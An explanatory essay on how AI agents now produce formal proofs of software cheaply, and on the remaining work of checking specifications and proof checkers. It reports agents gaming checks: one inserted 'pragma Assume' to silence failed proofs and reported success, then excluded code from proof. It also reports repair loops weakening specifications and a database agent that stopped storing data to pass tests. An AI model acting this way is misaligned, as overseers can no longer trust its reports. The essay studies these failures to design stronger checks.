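| RacerD replaced the planned proof tool | Help in time for the Android conversion | Races can get through |
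| Rust's new error messages and borrowing rules | Fewer rejections of safe code and quicker fixes | Same guarantee |
| TypeScript's optional, unsound types | Gradual conversion of existing JavaScript | Some type errors get through |

Moving Infer to code review and improving Rust made their checks more useful without weakening them. RacerD and TypeScript gained users by offering weaker guarantees. Facebook accepted this for RacerD because its engineers could not wait for a proof, and Microsoft accepted it for TypeScript because users had too much existing code to rewrite. Google avoided that rewriting problem with Rust by using it mainly for new code.

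These checks also differ in how easily someone under pressure can get round them. A Facebook developer could ignore Infer's comment, and a TypeScript team can loosen checking for a whole project by changing one setting. A Rust programmer can't turn off the borrow checker, but can write an `unsafe` block, which reviewers will see, or write the component in another language, which takes much more work than waiting for the compiler. This gives Rust's checks some protection from deadline pressure, which better error messages alone would not provide.

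## How much has AI cut the cost of producing a proof?

Rust's borrow checker tests every program against the same few rules, so the compiler can usually decide without help. Proving that a program does what its author intended takes much more guidance. Until recently specialists had to supply it, but AI can now supply much of it. In one comparison on the same job, AI reduced the human time by a factor of 20 to 40, though the comparison covered only one module and a fairly modest kind of proof.

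### Inside a repair loop

Suppose a team wants an AI to write a function that finds the largest number in an array. In Dafny, the specification takes three lines:

```dafny
requires a.Length > 0
ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> best >= a[k]
ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && best == a[k]
```

The array must not be empty, and the result must be at least as large as every element and be one of the elements. Without the last condition, the function could return the largest element plus one.

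In its first attempt, the AI sets `best` to 0 and goes through the array, replacing `best` whenever it meets a larger number. Dafny reports that it can't prove the conditions on the result. The fault is in the code, which returns 0 for an array containing only −5 and −2. Some checkers show a counterexample like this with the error. When they don't, the AI can find one by running a few tests. The AI then changes the starting value to the first element of the array.

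The function is now correct, but Dafny rejects it again with much the same message. A loop can run any number of times, so the prover doesn't check it round by round. It needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every round. The AI adds an invariant stating that `best` equals some element of the array and is at least as large as every element read so far, and that the current position never passes the end of the array. Once the loop has read the whole array, the invariant implies the specification, and Dafny accepts the function.

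The two rejections looked alike but needed different repairs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how the German security company secunet gave its AI agents a written guide for telling such cases apart. The agent decides whether a failure comes from a real bug, a missing condition on a function, a weak loop invariant, a missing statement about what the code leaves unchanged, or a limit of the prover. It tries easy repairs first and gives the prover more computing time only if those fail.

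The loop also needs a rule for when to give up. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) gave each attempt a small budget, after which the agent had to stop and report failure. A strict gate then counts the item as rejected, and it may become one of the cases that take a person d minutes in the queueing model.

Early loops were much less successful. Baldur, built by a team led by the University of Massachusetts Amherst, sent the failed proof and the prover's error back to a language model. Combined with another tool, it succeeded in nearly 66% of cases, according to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop technique to prevent software bugs* (2024). A later tool, Marmaragan, added annotations to existing code and completed all the open proofs for 50.7% of its benchmark. Neither result is directly comparable with the 2026 work, in which agents often wrote the code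 and specification as well.

### Why an unreliable author is good enough

If each attempt at a proof has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is 89% after ten attempts and almost 99% after twenty. Real attempts aren't independent, since an AI may make the same mistake each time. But a failed attempt uses only machine time, which is why Kleppmann is relaxed about models that produce nonsense, provided the checker is small and itself verified.

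Persistence becomes dangerous if the checker is unreliable. Suppose a piece of code is wrong and the checker mistakenly accepts 1% of invalid proofs. An AI that submits a hundred different proofs has a 63% chance of getting the code accepted. A checker that was good enough for a person who submitted one proof a month may not be good enough for an agent that submits hundreds in a night.

Lean's checker has had bugs. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the usual defence, which is to run the same proof through versions of the checker written in different programming languages, because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Faults elsewhere in the trusted base are harder to rule out. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes reported fuzzing a verified implementation of zlib and finding a buffer overflow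 in Lean's runtime, the support code that every Lean program relies on and that the proof assumed was correct.

An AI can also get around a sound checker by changing what the checker has to prove. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not complete some proofs inserted `pragma Assume`, an instruction that makes the prover accept a statement as fact, and reported success. A human reviewer noticed. After Philipp told the agents not to silence failed proofs this way, they began using another setting to exclude code from proof altogether. Banning that setting automatically would have been wrong, because some code needs it, such as the part that opens network connections. A person therefore has to review the exclusions, and better proof search doesn't save that time.

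### No crash on any input under 64 megabytes

The largest project so far began with existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz tests open-source libraries by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of a library.

In October 2026, the AI developer Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem announced that they had used Anthropic's model Claude to turn such tests into proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports proofs of security properties for 239 entry points across 123 libraries. The theorem for each entry point states that the compiled program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash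 Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks.

Fuzzing can't provide this guarantee. Even a ten-byte input has about 10²⁴ possible values, and a computer testing a billion per second would need 38 million years to try them all. One of the faults found was in an image decoder and appeared only with about 64 megabytes of data and more than 2 gigabytes of memory. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") also lists a counter that could drop below zero and make a decompression routine write outside its memory, and a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. It puts the total number of faults in the hundreds. Claude repaired faults and then proved the repaired versions.

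*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (Smith, 2026) reports about 180 million lines of proof, an average of 750,000 per entry point. That average is nearly four times the length of the whole seL4 proof, for a much weaker property. No person could read that much, but nobody has to, because the proof checker of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked the proofs against the specifications.

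The project needed little human time per specification because the fuzz tests already contained the requirement to be proved. "The program must not crash" applies to every library, much as Amazon's question about public access applies to every customer. Like the bounds condition on the array function, this requirement is narrow. An image decoder could turn every photograph upside down and still meet it.

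Anthropic and Theorem proved their theorems about machine instructions, so the proofs don't rely on the compiler, a large part of what would otherwise have to be trusted. The theorems do rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory and a program that does one thing at a time. Most phones and servers use other processors, which need a separately compiled version of each library. A fault that Claude found in the original code may well exist in those versions too, but the proof doesn't automatically apply to them.

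The figure of 239 counts only successes. Claude failed to prove some other targets, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications. Some libraries needed changes before Claude could prove anything about them. Users of those libraries benefit from the proofs only if the maintainers adopt the changes.

For a gate, the computing bill matters more than the number of lines, because a company would pay it for every submission. Anthropic expects better models and the reuse of proofs to reduce the cost substantially, which suggests it is still high enough to limit what people verify.

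### Sixteen hours and €150

Philipp's study shows more clearly what the work costs. The agents wrote cryptographic routines, network protocols and a messaging client in SPARK, a subset of the Ada language designed for proof. The collection has 77,700 lines, including a small module written by a person, and SPARK's prover completed 49,280 proof obligations for it. Philipp switched from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and noticed no difference in quality.

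A human supervisor chose among the agents' proposals, gave general hints and reviewed the results, but didn't write code or proofs. The agents finished every module they attempted, although several of the network protocols are only prototypes. The agents also wrote proofs for two proof obligations that SPARK's automatic provers could not prove, using Isabelle, the proof assistant the seL4 team had used.

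Three of the modules took about 16 hours of supervision in total and €150 in AI model fees. One of them was FrodoKEM, a method for exchanging secret keys that is meant to withstand quantum computers. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write and prove a comparable version. With AI it took about six hours of supervision, a fortieth of the time. Philipp raises that to a twentieth to account for reviewing the code and building the agents' guide.

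At an assumed wage of €60 an hour, the 16 hours of supervision would cost €960, more than six times the AI fees, so most of the cost would remain even if the models were free. The agents produced many of the later modules with little supervision, some in a single run, so the human share may fall further. A full run of the prover still takes hours, so a gate of this kind would be slow even with no queue.

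Both versions of FrodoKEM had proofs of the same property, so this comparison is fairer than most. The proofs established only that the code has no run-time errors, as in Airbus's use of Astrée. The agents proved that some simpler routines, including the hash functions and the widely used AES encryption, compute the right result, but they did not prove this for any of the quantum-resistant methods or network protocols.

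A gate that relied on proof alone would have let through two faults that testing exposed. In SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, an agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded, and the program could open a connection to OpenSSH, the standard implementation, but the first encrypted message failed. In FrodoKEM, one routine was correct only for the smallest of the standard's key sizes, and published test data for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. The project ran about 1,600 tests in addition to the proofs.

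### An expert working full time

Hickey tested how much one person could do with a team of agents. In 37 days of July and August 2026, he directed Claude agents that made 2,087 commits (recorded changes) to a collection of mathematical proofs in Lean, which grew from nothing to more than 320,000 lines. A separate seven-day part of the project included a verified compiler with about 5,000 lines of Lean and the design of a small processor. Hickey did not review the proofs, but he read the statements the agents had proved and decided whether they were the ones he wanted.

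Hickey measured the last 4.86 days of the work in detail. In that time the agents added 56,951 lines of Lean, and he was engaged for 37 hours and 21 minutes. That is only about 2.4 seconds per added line, but nearly eight hours a day. The measure is coarse because it counts short breaks as engagement. Still, his transcripts show that his involvement grew over the five weeks. He moved from operating the agents to making decisions about designs and statements, and the agents produced enough work to fill the time he had saved.

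The agents could also work alone. In the mathematical part, 43% of commits came when Hickey had given no instructions for at least an hour. The longest such period with any commits lasted almost 21 hours. He and the agents had settled the designs beforehand, so this is stronger evidence that proof search can run overnight than that the whole project can.

No invalid proof entered the collection, but the agents kept making other mistakes. The last entry in Hickey's log of design errors caught by the checker or by other agents is number 256. Many of these errors involved claims that the checker could not check, such as a measurement stated too broadly, so he had a second agent examine every result.

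Hickey concludes that proof has become essential to productivity at this speed, but his attempt to measure its cost was inconclusive. The project calculated how much verification added to the cost of the work, then withdrew the figure the same day, after another run changed it by a factor of 52. The original claim had ruled out an overhead of 10 to 100 times, but one of the three runs fell in that range. Hickey also used ordinary consumer subscriptions, which don't show what each theorem cost.

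Hickey specialises in formal methods and once built a proof system, and he does not claim that others would get the same results. Most of the 320,000 lines concern prime numbers rather than software. The processor design contains less formal work than the project's title might suggest. In the version submitted on 10 August, 288 of the 902 one-bit storage elements came from designs checked in Lean, and agents wrote the rest in the ordinary way.

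### Where engineers still did the proofs

Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) relied on AI for much less of the work in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*. Their company, Runtime Verification, wanted to prove properties of cryptographic code already in use. One tool translated the Rust code into Lean, engineers wrote the specifications, and specialised AI provers tried to complete the proofs.

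A short function sets how much of a calculation a cryptographic protocol may do in one round by taking the smallest of several limits. The engineers stated six theorems about it. An AI prover called Aleph completed proofs of two, which the team accepted on consecutive days in February 2026. One theorem is that the function's result never exceeds the permitted maximum. The other is that it never exceeds the distance left to the target, although the published version covers only the case where no further input is waiting.

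A proof of these facts has to handle each subtraction that might fail and each branch of the code, even though the facts sound obvious for a function that takes a minimum. Aleph did this well, and it also found that one of the first theorem's assumptions was unnecessary. The other four theorems still had `sorry` in place of proofs. Two out of six is not a success rate, because those four were waiting for another run or for a person, but a strict gate would have blocked the function.

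Elsewhere in the project, engineers found the loop invariants, did the harder algebra and chose what to assume about outside code. Klaus and colleagues say AI sped up some of the work but didn't change its basic structure. They don't report hours worked, so we can't compare the time saved with Philipp's.

Philipp's agents wrote their own loop invariants, but Klaus and colleagues' provers did not. The difference may come from the models, SPARK's helpful error messages or the harder properties that Klaus and colleagues wanted to prove. Klaus and colleagues also had to work with existing code, while Philipp's agents could choose how to write theirs. The translation tools could not handle some of the existing code, so the engineers rewrote its mathematical core in a simpler form and proved that instead. People must then check that the simpler version matches the real code.

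Aleph's developers report that it solves 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of problems from a mathematics competition. These problems are already stated precisely, so nobody has to translate them from production code first. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, from the verification company Galois, reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, completed many difficult proof steps but needed an expert to act as its project manager.

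### Keeping old proofs valid

A proof can stop working when the code changes. The seL4 team spent a person-year re-proving the system after adding one new feature. Updating the prover can also break a proof, even if the code stays the same. A new version usually finds most proofs more easily, but it searches in a different order and may miss one that the old version found.

*Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) gives an example from AdaCore, the company that develops SPARK's tools. Seven years earlier, Ochem had proved some code for copying data in memory correct. The code was still correct, but the latest prover could no longer show it. The repair was routine work that involved running the proof, finding the checks that failed, and allowing more time and adding hints where necessary. It would have taken several days, and Ochem had postponed it for years because it was hard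 to justify spending time on code known to work.

Ochem eventually gave the job to an AI agent, together with the original blog post about the proof. This kind of repair should suit a loop well because the agent starts with the information that a proof existed, a specification, and old hints that explain much of the reasoning. Ochem says the approach works because of this context.

Agents could save an organisation with many proofs a lot of work. Suppose it has 1,000 verified modules, each new version of the prover breaks 5% of the proofs, and a person needs two days to repair one. Every upgrade requires 100 working days of repairs. If agents can repair nine out of ten broken proofs, people need only ten days to repair the rest. Without agents, a manager would be tempted to exempt old modules from the gate or never to upgrade.

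Staying with an old version of the prover keeps the gate strict but causes compatibility problems later. Klaus and colleagues at first could not combine their tools in one project because each required a different version of Lean. The maintainers had to coordinate before the work could continue.

An agent that repairs proofs must not be able to change the specification, because weakening it is often the easiest way to make a broken proof pass. Hickey barred the agents that wrote proofs from altering the statements they were proving, and treated any change to a statement as a design decision.

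### How much cheaper than before?

If we assume 2,000 working hours in a person-year, we can convert the earlier figures for seL4 and CompCert into a rough working time per line of code. Philipp doesn't give separate hours for the 3,800-line SSH prototype, but even if it took all 16 hours recorded for the three modules, that would be about 15 seconds per line.

| Project | What the proof shows | Human time per line of code |
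|---|---|---|
| seL4, by hand | The C code does what the specification says | About 3 hours |
| CompCert, by hand | The compiled program behaves like the original | About 1 hour |
| SSH prototype, with AI | The program has no run-time errors | 15 seconds or less |

On these numbers, AI made proof about 700 times cheaper than it was for seL4. This comparison is misleading, mainly because the SSH prototype has a much weaker guarantee. If seL4's specification had two fields in the right order, the team could not have missed code that swapped them. The figures also cover different work. CompCert's hours include writing the compiler, while the seL4 figure leaves out the 9 person-years spent on tools and libraries. Today's agents use tools that other people spent decades building, so a human team starting now would also get part of the saving.

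Counting lines of proof doesn't help measure how much AI has cut the cost of producing one. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) says that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, while Leroy's own earlier figures give about five times. An AI can also write a long proof almost as easily as a short one. Claude produced 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days for Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, but we can infer little from that length about how hard the work was.

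Philipp's estimate of a 20- to 40-fold saving is therefore the best available, though it covers only one module and one modest property. The Rust-to-Lean project suggests a smaller saving for harder properties of existing code, but nobody on the project measured it. If a twentyfold saving did apply to a second kernel like seL4, the extra $1 million for its proof would fall to $50,000. If it prevented bugs with an expected cost of $5 million, a company that bore more than 1% of that loss would gain from paying for the proof.

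Proof can also save money by finding mistakes early. Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* reports that the company, which develops blockchain software, began modelling the rules for account balances in Rocq before anyone had written the code. This exposed a design fault within a few weeks. Managers have less reason to skip a gate that pays for itself, as Rust seems to at Google.

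Most of these results come from companies that sell AI models, verification services or proof tools. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that start-ups are building systems that could verify in hours or days what takes experts years, though he adds that software is messier than mathematics and harder to train an AI on. Outsiders can run the checker on any proof the developers publish, so commercial interest matters less there than for working hours, computing costs and failed attempts, which outsiders mostly have to take on trust.

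Human time is still the main difficulty for a gate. If the SSH prototype took five hours of supervision, roughly the average for the three modules, it needed about eight minutes of supervision per hundred lines. The desk in the queueing model started with six minutes per item and could not keep up when volume doubled.

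## Does cheaper proof leave people with the specification to check?

People still spend some of their time deciding what to prove. Specialists who spent months writing a proof by hand had many chances to notice that its specification was too weak. An AI can now prove a statement overnight without anyone having read it closely, and the proof checker will accept the proof whether or not the statement is useful.

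### A valid proof of a useless function

Suppose a team wants a function that sorts a list of numbers, and specifies it in Dafny with one condition on the result:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

Under this condition, no number in `b` may come before a smaller one. The function ignores its input and returns an empty list, which has no numbers in the wrong order, so Dafny accepts the function. The proof is valid for every input, even though the function never sorts the numbers it is given.

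The team can add conditions, but it is easy to stop too early:

| What the specification requires of the result | A wrong function that still passes |
|---|---|
| The numbers are in order | Returns an empty list |
| Also, the result is as long as the input | Returns that many zeros |
| Also, every number in the result occurs in the input | Repeats the smallest number |
| The numbers are in order, and each occurs as often as in the input | None |

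The last version adds only one line to the original, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, which requires each value to occur equally often in the two lists. For plain numbers, exactly one list meets both conditions. If the team sorts customer records by surname, it may also want customers with the same surname to stay in their original order, which requires another condition.

Assumptions can make a proof worthless too. A statement "if A, then B" is true whenever A is impossible, whatever B is. Engineers call this vacuity. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) gives an example from FaithformBench, which tests how well AI translates mathematics into formal statements. The AI had to translate the deliberately false claim that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. But the AI declared x to be a natural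 number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so anyone can prove that the answer is 51, or any other number.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) traces automatic vacuity detection to a 2001 paper by Beer and colleagues, and commercial model checkers now include it as a standard step. It still finds mistakes. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) reports 2 vacuous properties among 207 in a collection of industrial control programs. One concerned two pumps that were supposed to take turns, but the second never ran.

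### What a 99% verification rate can hide

The word "verified" covers all these cases, from the empty list to a fully specified sort. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three "failure surfaces". The verifier may reject the program. It may accept a program whose postconditions never mention the specification written for it. Or the postconditions may mention a specification that doesn't capture what the user wanted.

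They measured the gap between acceptance and the use of a specification by having Claude Opus 4.7 attempt Python exercises ten times each. The model wrote Dafny first, following a published method with its original prompt.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
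| Accepted programs with a postcondition that mentions the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The 1.9% is the share of programs with a postcondition that names something from a separate specification file. Vempaty and colleagues stress that a program can fail this test and still have a meaningful proof. A postcondition such as `r == 2 * x` fails because it names nothing from the file, while one that names a condition from the file passes even if that condition is always true. The figure therefore doesn't show that 98% of the proofs were empty.

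It also doesn't show that the code was wrong, since 92.6% of the HumanEval attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The pass rate was 14 percentage points lower for programs with a postcondition, but only 86 programs had one, and they may have come from harder exercises.

Of the accepted HumanEval programs, 94.7% had no postcondition, which the 99.1% figure alone does not reveal. For these programs, Dafny could show that the program always finishes and makes no illegal reads, but not that it returns the right answer in general. The prompt probably explains much of this, because its example has no postcondition and lists expected answers that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. A different prompt might have produced very different numbers.

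Vempaty and colleagues then tested their own system, VCG, which rejects any component whose postconditions do not mention the specification. In an internal audit before they added this rule, they found that about 27% of accepted components would have failed it. With the rule in place, some Rust programs still failed hidden tests even though every component had passed: 124 of 1,080 (11.5%) on one benchmark and 229 of 1,545 (14.8%) on a harder one. Weak specifications may have caused some of these failures, and errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust may have caused others.

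The remaining 1,316 programs on the harder benchmark passed both the proof and the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues then applied stricter checks, including whether each specification allowed the right inputs, accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535 programs (41%) passed. So most of the programs behaved correctly in tests even though something in the formal work, probably the specification, fell short. A weak specification does no harm when the code first passes the gate, but it can later let an agent's change break something that used to work.

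The exercises were small and one AI model wrote all the programs, so the percentages may not apply to company software. Separating the three questions still works there, and a manager who hears that AI has verified a system can ask all three.

### How a repair loop can lower the bar

When one AI writes both the specification and the proof, a repair loop can weaken the specification without anyone intending it. The loop stops at the first version that passes, and weak specifications pass more easily.

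Suppose a share w of the AI's attempts happen to weaken the specification, and these always pass. The other attempts keep the full specification and pass with probability q. If attempts are independent, the chance that the loop ends with a weakened specification is:

w / (w + (1 − w) × q)

If 5% of attempts weaken the specification and honest attempts succeed 20% of the time, about 21% of the accepted items have a weakened specification. For harder items, where honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, the share is 72%. A reader who spot-checks a few easy items could therefore greatly underestimate how many accepted items have a weakened specification.

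Better proof search raises q and so reduces this drift, which gives some support to the view that easier proofs will keep gates sound. But training can increase the drift. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug.

There is good evidence that AI-written specifications often differ from what people asked for. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent for which 89.5% of its graduate-level mathematical statements compiled in Lean, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. All the specially trained translators in FaithformBench sometimes turned a false claim into a provable one without flagging the change, and those best at translating true claims did this most.

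In another test, researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a widely used database, keeps copies of its data in agreement. Claude essentially reproduced the specification from the appendix of the original research paper on the algorithm Etcd uses. The specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. In that benchmark, specifications from leading models scored almost 100% for syntax but about 46% for agreement with the real system.

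These studies measure how often AI gets a specification wrong, not how much a repair loop makes it worse. The error rate before any repair can also be much lower. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) found that language models preserved the intended behaviour in 92% of preconditions and postconditions, although only 31.4% of the results verified. Still, a loop that kept retrying the failures would have many chances to end on a specification that doesn't preserve the intended behaviour.

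The simplest defence is to settle the statement to be proved before the search for a proof begins, as Hickey did. Lean's comparator tool enforces this. According to Lean's documentation, a person puts the approved statement in a separate file, and the tool accepts a submission only if it proves exactly that statement, uses no assumptions beyond a permitted list and passes Lean's checker. The check takes no human time per proof. But according to Lean's instructions, the result is meaningful only if the approved statement is correct.

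Approving a statement can be hard even for experts. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations passed Lean's check, but when Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* ("A Brazilian behind the scenes of a revolution in mathematics") interviewed de Moura, mathematicians were still discussing whether the proof answers the original question.

### Bugs that the proof never covered

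Even a good specification applies only to the code that someone chose to verify. The AI-written version of zlib is a useful test because kirancodes searched it for bugs in April 2026. He gave a Claude agent the code without its theorems or documentation, so that the agent would not stop looking for bugs after seeing that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzing programs for about 19 hours, completing more than 105 million executions.

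It found no memory faults in the library's own code, but it did find two bugs. One was the overflow in Lean's runtime. The other was in the part that opens archive files, which used the size recorded in a file without checking it and could run out of memory as a result. The library's developers had proved theorems about compression and decompression, but none about opening archives.

Someone who downloads a verified zip library could reasonably assume the proofs cover opening a zip file, especially since that code is the first to handle an untrusted file. To prevent bugs like the one in the archive code, someone has to write another specification. The runtime bug could affect any Lean program that allocates the same kind of array, but one fix repairs them all.

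Lean's proof checker also had faults in 2026. A soundness fault lets a checker accept a proof of something false, and one false statement is enough to prove anything else. Patrick Hulin found such a fault with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean (2026) released a correction on 22 July. The fault did not affect people who used comparator.

A more serious fault came to light three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported it. According to the developers' own account, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, they pushed a correction an hour later. Lean (2026) released the corrected version the same day. This fault did affect comparator.

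A second, independent checker did not always help. Kumar's false proof also got through a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean, because that copy still had an unrelated bug that nanoda's developers had just fixed. An up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Another checker, lean4lean, shared the original fault because its developers had copied that part of the design from Lean. A second checker therefore helps most if different people designed it and the organisation keeps it current.

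On 10 August Lean (2026) corrected three more soundness faults and a possible fourth. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a later fault outside the checker, in which compiled code and its mathematical definition gave different results. The developers corrected the memory-safety part in about three hours and the rest within five days. A proof that relies on compiled code has to list that reliance as an extra assumption, so a strict gate can reject the proof.

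None of these faults is likely to spoil an honest proof by accident, since someone has to construct a proof to exploit them. But AI helped people find at least three of them, so an organisation that uses a gate to check AI output can't assume nobody will try to exploit them. It also has to recheck its old proofs after each fix to the checker. Computers can do this without people, so faults in the checker are easier to manage at high volume than faults in specifications.

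### Testing a specification before trusting it

*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024) explains that no algorithm can guarantee that a specification matches what a user meant, because the intention exists only in informal language. Tools can still catch particular mistakes and reduce how much people have to read.

People save the most checking when one specification covers many items. They had to approve the no-crash requirement only once, and Claude then proved it for 239 entry points. The requirement that decompressing compressed data returns the original is also easy to reuse. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives it as an example of an essential requirement that holds for any content and any setting. But a "compressor" that returned its input unchanged would meet this requirement, so it needs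 to be paired with another, such as a rule about the format or size of the compressed data.

Specifications can also come from existing tests and records. *Can Code Specify a System Precisely Enough to Formally Verify It?* (Dubray, 2026) builds on a method that grades a specification against traces, which are logs of what the running system did. Claude's specification for Etcd would probably have scored badly. But a system's past behaviour includes its bugs, so a specification that matches the logs exactly may require those bugs.

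Examples also cover only some of the possible inputs, a limit that *VerusEval* (2026) notes for specifications in Rust. And examples of correct behaviour can't reveal that a specification accepts wrong answers. If the input is [3, 1, 2], the weak sorting specification correctly accepts [1, 2, 3]. Someone has to try a wrong answer, such as the empty list, to find that it accepts that too.

In mutation testing, a tool deliberately adds a small fault to a program and reruns the checks. Republic World's *AI-Generated Code Has a Testing Problem. Here's How to Address It* gives the example of a shop where refunds above $500 need a manager's approval. If someone deletes the approval check from the program and every test still passes, the tests do not cover that rule. Mutation testing also works for specifications, because a faulty program that still has a valid proof points to a missing condition.

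Planted faults are harder to interpret with proofs than with tests, though. A failed test shows that the program gave a wrong answer, but a proof may fail only because the prover couldn't handle the changed code. The fault then counts as caught even though the specification would have allowed it. Running the faulty program and checking its answers directly against the specification avoids this problem, but covers only the inputs that someone runs. A person also has to look at the planted faults that aren't caught, since some changes are harmless. But it's often easier to judge whether a refund without approval is acceptable than to notice a missing line in a formula.

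Checks for vacuity need less human attention. The tool in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and tries the proof again. If the proof still works, the assumptions probably contradict each other. The researchers added this check after missing a contradiction in a statement about Fresnel integrals.

They had missed it even though a translation of the statement back into plain language looked faithful. Such translations are the most obvious way to help people who can't read formal notation, but a reader can understand every assumption and still not notice that no number satisfies all of them.

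Having another AI read the specifications has limits too. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in specifications for Rust programs. If 2,000 specifications arrived each day and 10% were faulty, judges with the same miss rate would let 50 faulty ones through daily. That may be good enough for a first filter but not for a strict gate.

A more readable notation avoids the risk that a translation hides something. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, recommends considering Quint, a specification language that looks like TypeScript and has a simulator that generates example runs. Amazon went further: instead of showing customers the access policy, it showed them who could reach their data under it. Both approaches let people judge consequences, which they usually understand better than formulas.

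### Which requirements fit in a line or two

How much these methods help depends on what the gate is for. Some requirements are short because they apply to almost any program. Others look just as short until someone tries to write them precisely:

| Requirement | Short version | What people still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| No crash | The program exits normally on every input | The largest input and the model of the machine |
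| No leak | Changing a secret never changes what an outsider can observe | Whether timing counts, and exceptions such as a login page that reveals whether a password is right |
| Refunds | Nobody refunds more than $500 without a manager's approval | Whether two refunds of $300 count together, and whether managers can approve their own |
| Safe temperature | The tank never gets hotter than 90°C | How the heater, the sensors and the liquid behave |

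Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* argues that formal methods have succeeded mainly with compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels because these have natural specifications. Their requirements are mathematically simple, people agree on them, they apply at a clear boundary and they change slowly. Most software lacks such specifications. Galois' doubts are more convincing because it sells formal verification and would gain from claiming that it applies more widely.

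PDF is its main example. The format has a published standard and many programs that read it, yet Galois spent several years on a formal description that didn't match existing PDF readers or settle how they should behave. Many PDF files break the standard, and each reader repairs them in its own way so that users can open them. Galois could not say whether most files in a large collection were good or bad. Making proof easier would not have helped, because nobody had decided what to prove.

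Business rules raise the same difficulty. When Galois asks clients whether a specification should allow some unusual behaviour, the clients often haven't thought about it. When a system contradicts its written requirements, the client may reply that the team changed the rule six months ago. An AI can find these questions faster than a consultant, but someone with authority over, say, refunds still has to answer them, and answer them again when the refund policy changes.

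A faithful translation of a business rule can still have no effect. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (2026) examined 113 formal clauses that people had derived from written access rules. One check looks for clauses that would block a request the system should allow. Twelve of the 113 passed only because they applied to no request at all. One of them restricted "Registered Private Receivers" in a system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered. Three people formalised that rule independently, and all three wrote a clause that covered nothing. Requiring each clause to cover at least one request exposed the problem without extra computation, but someone still has to find out whether the rule or the data is wrong.

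Some requirements are so obvious that nobody writes them down. Lorica describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, and still passed its tests. It is easy to specify that a database must keep what users give it, once someone has thought of it. The more freedom an AI has in how it does a job, the more of these unstated requirements it can violate.

When a proof covers effects in the physical world, people also have to check its model of that world. A proof that a tank stays below 90°C may assume that the sensor works and the liquid heats evenly, and engineers can test both assumptions. Nobody has a comparable model of how a customer will react to an email or how a market will respond to a new price.

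A strict gate can therefore do little to judge the quality of general AI output, such as a legal memo, a research plan or medical advice. But it can restrict what an AI agent does while producing that output, such as how much money the agent spends, which files it opens and whom it contacts. Most organisations could share such limits, as Amazon's customers share the question about public access. *Bounded Loops* cautions that the checks around today's agents are usually handwritten and have no equivalent of vacuity detection, so a limit that never applies can go unnoticed.

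Galois predicts that once proofs are easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is more hopeful, partly because people have moved from asking how to prove something to asking what they can prove about it. Galois also sees some hope, because better tools opened programming, once a specialist skill, to hundreds of millions of people.

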